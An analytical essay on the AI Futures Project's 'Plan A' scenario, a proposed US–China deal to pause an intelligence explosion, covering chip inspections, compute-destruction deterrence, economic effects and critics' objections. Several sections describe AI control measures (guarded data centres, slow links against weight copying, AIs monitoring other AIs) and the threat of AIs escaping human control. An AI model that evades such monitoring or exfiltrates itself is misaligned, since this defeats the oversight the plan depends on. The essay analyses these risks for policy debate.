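In the story, AI keeps improving through 2027 and 2028, but people still have to manage it. It becomes the main issue in the 2028 election, and the new president has five broad options.

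| Plan | What the United States does | How it treats China |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Races |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safety rules that cost a few months at most | Races, a little more slowly |
| B | Adds similar rules | Races, and may sabotage Chinese AI |
| A | Slows down for about a decade and makes AI research public | Makes a verified deal |
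| S ("shut it all down") | Stops development | Makes a deal to stop |

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* looks a lot like Plan B, since OpenBrain pauses briefly while American cyberattacks hold DeepCent back. The team also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, in which negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. *AI 2027* never gave such a concrete reason for its failed talks.

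In Plan A, a series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that it is losing control of AI. Its analysts still insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation. Kokotajlo offers American officials three reasons to agree. The AIs might escape human control, a president or chief executive might use them to become a dictator, and frightened rivals might start a war. He hopes that someone who rejects one or two of these reasons will accept another. An official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should also care whether it remains a democracy.

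China's main reason for accepting the deal is that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. It also gains access to American research. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power, which the deal locks in. Kokotajlo regards these terms as a starting point for negotiation.

### What the deal bans and how inspectors check it

The deal's central ban is on an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* explains that both countries first pause the training of new models, while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined them in a consortium. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing.

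Next, inspectors have to find the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can station auditors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed buyers. For chips already sold, they use customer records and look for data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Kokotajlo's team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The owners then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. The team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre.

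Training then resumes under a shared limit on how capable a model may be, and both countries raise the limit together. Companies publish their training methods and other research. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that Kokotajlo wants them to disclose "everything but the model weights". Keeping the weights secret prevents a terrorist from downloading a model and stripping out its safeguards. Customers' conversations also stay private.

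In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Network connections there are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour, and people search visitors for storage devices. The team assumes that the AIs aren't clever enough to get out at this point, but not that they are trustworthy.

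### What happens to a cheater

If China hid the missing 1.5% of chips, it could secretly train a military AI. The declared projects would have about 66 times as much computing power, but the secret project could eventually overtake them by ignoring the limit they follow. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade, and puts the secret project's chance of victory below 10% because it would also have to go undetected the whole time.

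A country might also abandon the deal openly. That could be worse than having no deal, because the world would have kept building data centres while it lasted. Kokotajlo says a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to fuel that a spark could ignite. How much harm they add depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, and the chance of extinction was only 10%, a failed deal could be a disaster.

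The team's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's homeland. American chips also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If either country goes back to racing, both should end up with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Scenario scrutiny ought to produce arrangements like this, since the danger becomes obvious only when someone works out what happens if the deal collapses in its sixth year.

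The arrangement also changes the payoffs. In the toy game with the bigger prize, racing scored one point more than slowing down, whatever the other country did. If racing meant losing new data centres worth more than one point, slowing down would score higher.

### An economy that doubles every year

The word "slowdown" is slightly misleading, because the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. The participating countries later ration computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year, a rate that would make an economy 32 times as large in five years. The cap is partly meant to keep the peace. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would be nine times bigger than China after ten years.

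By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The others live on a "citizens' dividend", which the government pays out of the income from AIs and robots. Alexander says the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for an extreme fall in prices. ITmedia puts the 2035 figure at around $1 million. Kokotajlo expects people to be very well off materially, but thinks the social changes would be bewildering.

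Alexander calls this the team's "pleasant fantasy". It depends on voters and politicians trusting AI advisers enough to adopt sensible policies they would normally fight over. I find it less convincing than the chip inspections, because it assumes that better advice can supply political wisdom.

### Does it still lead to superintelligence?

Plan A still ends with superintelligence, which advocates of a halt will probably object to. The team says that 2040 is not a deadline and that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would be happy to wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs said they needed that long.

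But the team also gives reasons to hurry. Treaties tend not to last. The Iran nuclear deal held for barely two years by Alexander's count, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Secret projects become more dangerous over time, and better chips and algorithms make them easier to hide. If the deal can't last much beyond 2040, a promise to wait indefinitely means little.

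Plan A differs most sharply from MIRI's draft treaty on research into better training methods, which MIRI would ban and Plan A would publish. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI's technical governance team uses, a model that took 100,000 chips to train in 2030 would take about 400 in 2035. Alexander accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Kokotajlo argues that publishing helps safety researchers make faster progress and lets outsiders see what values a company is giving its AIs. Both arguments are good, and which one matters more depends on whether alignment research improves faster than the computation needed for training falls.

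Kokotajlo thinks ten years probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers working without advanced AI, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries carry out Plan A. Someone who advocates a halt could reasonably call that an appalling risk to take deliberately. Kokotajlo would agree, but he believes the alternatives are worse.

### Could anyone check it?

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. Inspectors can also be spies, so a country that offers more reassurance may expose more of its secrets. Plan A avoids part of this problem, because companies have fewer research secrets to protect if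 they publish their methods. It helps less with secrets that belong to private customers or armed forces.

The verification equipment isn't ready either. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on. David isn't an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but Alexander also says the technology needs another year or two. A country that wanted to sign in 2029 would have to start work on the technology soon.

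Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a simpler scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would log how they use their chips and move some of them away from research that makes AI more capable. In one example, the share spent on that research falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that basic accounting wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra safeguards could bring the error down to about 6%. That is encouraging, but it is their own estimate, and nobody has run such a system.

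In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the plan's data centres in Canada and Mongolia because he says it treats both countries as convenient land, as if their governments would have no say. He also expects exposed data centres to make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that believes its data centres are about to be destroyed has a reason to strike first, perhaps on a false alarm. A government with nuclear submarines can wait, since a submarine can survive an attack and retaliate later.

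The team's partial answer is that destroying a foreign data centre kills far fewer people than a nuclear exchange. But the lower death toll also makes an attack more tempting. The team's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions another version of the plan, which would slow AI mainly by limiting the supply of chips. That would leave less spare computing power to destroy, and the limit would be easier to enforce. This version looks better to me, though it would presumably give up some of the growth that makes the original attractive.

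### Would China and America agree?

Kokotajlo concedes China probably wouldn't accept the deal now. He thinks its leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds if incidents frighten them, or if they realise that superintelligence is only a few years away and they aren't going to catch up.

As far as anyone can tell, China's government had not been racing to superintelligence as of mid-2026, so a deal to enforce a tie in that race would have had little appeal. The deal becomes appealing once Beijing believes that superintelligence is close and will decide who dominates, but that belief is also the one most likely to make Beijing start racing. American diplomats would therefore have to offer the deal at about the same time as they made the danger clear.

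A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog raised the opposite worry, that Beijing might sign too eagerly. The deal would slow America down, which could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit even if its secret project failed. The suspicion is reasonable, though China's declared projects would have to slow down too. Smuggled chips could cause trouble even if both governments were honest, because Beijing may not know where they all are and so couldn't prove that it had declared them.

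The American half of the deal is at least as doubtful. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalled that only a president as hawkish as Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could put this deal together.

Kokotajlo answers that governments can change course quickly. He cites the Trump administration, which opposed all AI regulation and then ordered a halt to deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. He also compares the deal to US–Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials from both countries coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. In the team's roughly 100 war games, the US and China have quite often agreed to a global shutdown, usually after a superintelligent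 AI had already gone rogue. That supports his claim that a crisis can make a deal possible, but it also suggests the crisis may come too late for a deal to help.

He has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese companies build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee members who vote to race assume that any pause gives China the lead.

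### People who don't want to slow down

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulated badly. They would prepare for a slowdown but begin one only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Meanwhile, they want to speed up work on verification and extend America's lead over China, which would gain time and give American negotiators more leverage. A longer lead might make China keener on a deal, as Kokotajlo expects, or make American leaders feel they don't need one.

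People who want faster growth object that any delay means losing lives and wealth. Alexander replies that Plan A would bring faster progress than they hope for, with triple-digit growth and a cure for cancer by 2035. This argument works only on people who already believe that AI could transform the economy within a few years. Someone who expects steady, ordinary progress sees new rules without these benefits, and Alexander admits that if AI merely produces some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

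Other critics called the chip rules Orwellian. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the rules with American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. The makers and sellers of those medicines register with the government and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14. The comparison is fair for factories and warehouses, but Plan A would also let China switch off American chips, a power no foreign government has over American pharmacies.

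### Other writers' ways out

In the rival scenarios that *AI 2027* prompted, the US and China get out of the race by other means. In Yitzi's, the market crash, the conflict over Taiwan and the protests slow the race without any agreement. The two governments don't have to trust each other, but they also haven't promised anything, so the race could resume as soon as investors regained confidence. The prize entry with the papal speech relies on moral persuasion, which seems a bit less strange after Vance's remark about the Church.

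Plan A requires more than either of these stories, because two rival governments must choose to act before a disaster forces them to. It also explains how each government could catch the other cheating.

### Does Plan A answer the critics?

Plan A addresses much of Huang's complaint about *AI 2027*. It offers five options, while *AI 2027* had two endings, and people rather than AIs negotiate the peace. In the introduction, the team also writes that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", so readers who took the slowdown ending for a plan can now see that the team considers it a bad outcome.

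The answer is weaker because Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because its authors had a good forecasting record, and the same authors now give a deal like this at most a 20% chance. An official who trusts their forecasts more than their advice could conclude that the race will go ahead anyway. The authors could hardly have hidden the figure, and inflating it would have been worse.

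Kokotajlo also hopes that publishing the plan will make a deal more likely. He told 80,000 Hours that by talking about options that governments aren't considering now, "perhaps we can make them be on the table". This is close to Huang's argument that descriptions of the future help to create it. When she raised that argument against *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect to have that much influence. A plan may influence people more than a forecast does, but he can't consistently rely on that influence for the second scenario and dismiss it for the first.

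The two scenarios may also have had audiences of very different sizes. 80,000 Hours says that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, but no comparable figure for *AI 2040* seems to be public. Axios, Semafor and *The Washington Post* covered the new scenario, as did outlets in other languages, including Japanese and Croatian. The *AI 2027* website now links to it at the top of the page, where new visitors can see it, but people who visited before the link was added may have missed it.

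Semafor asked Kokotajlo whether an optimistic message might be more persuasive than fear. He said the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that "more savvy people" might turn the plan into something inspiring. That attitude is sensible for a forecast, which can be accurate without convincing anyone, but it suits Plan A less well because the plan only works if somebody convinces the US and Chinese governments.

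Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he wants terms like "Plan A" to be part of the public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, which relays his interview with *The Washington Post*. There may not be much time for that, since his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In the scenario, the two countries don't sign a deal until 2029.
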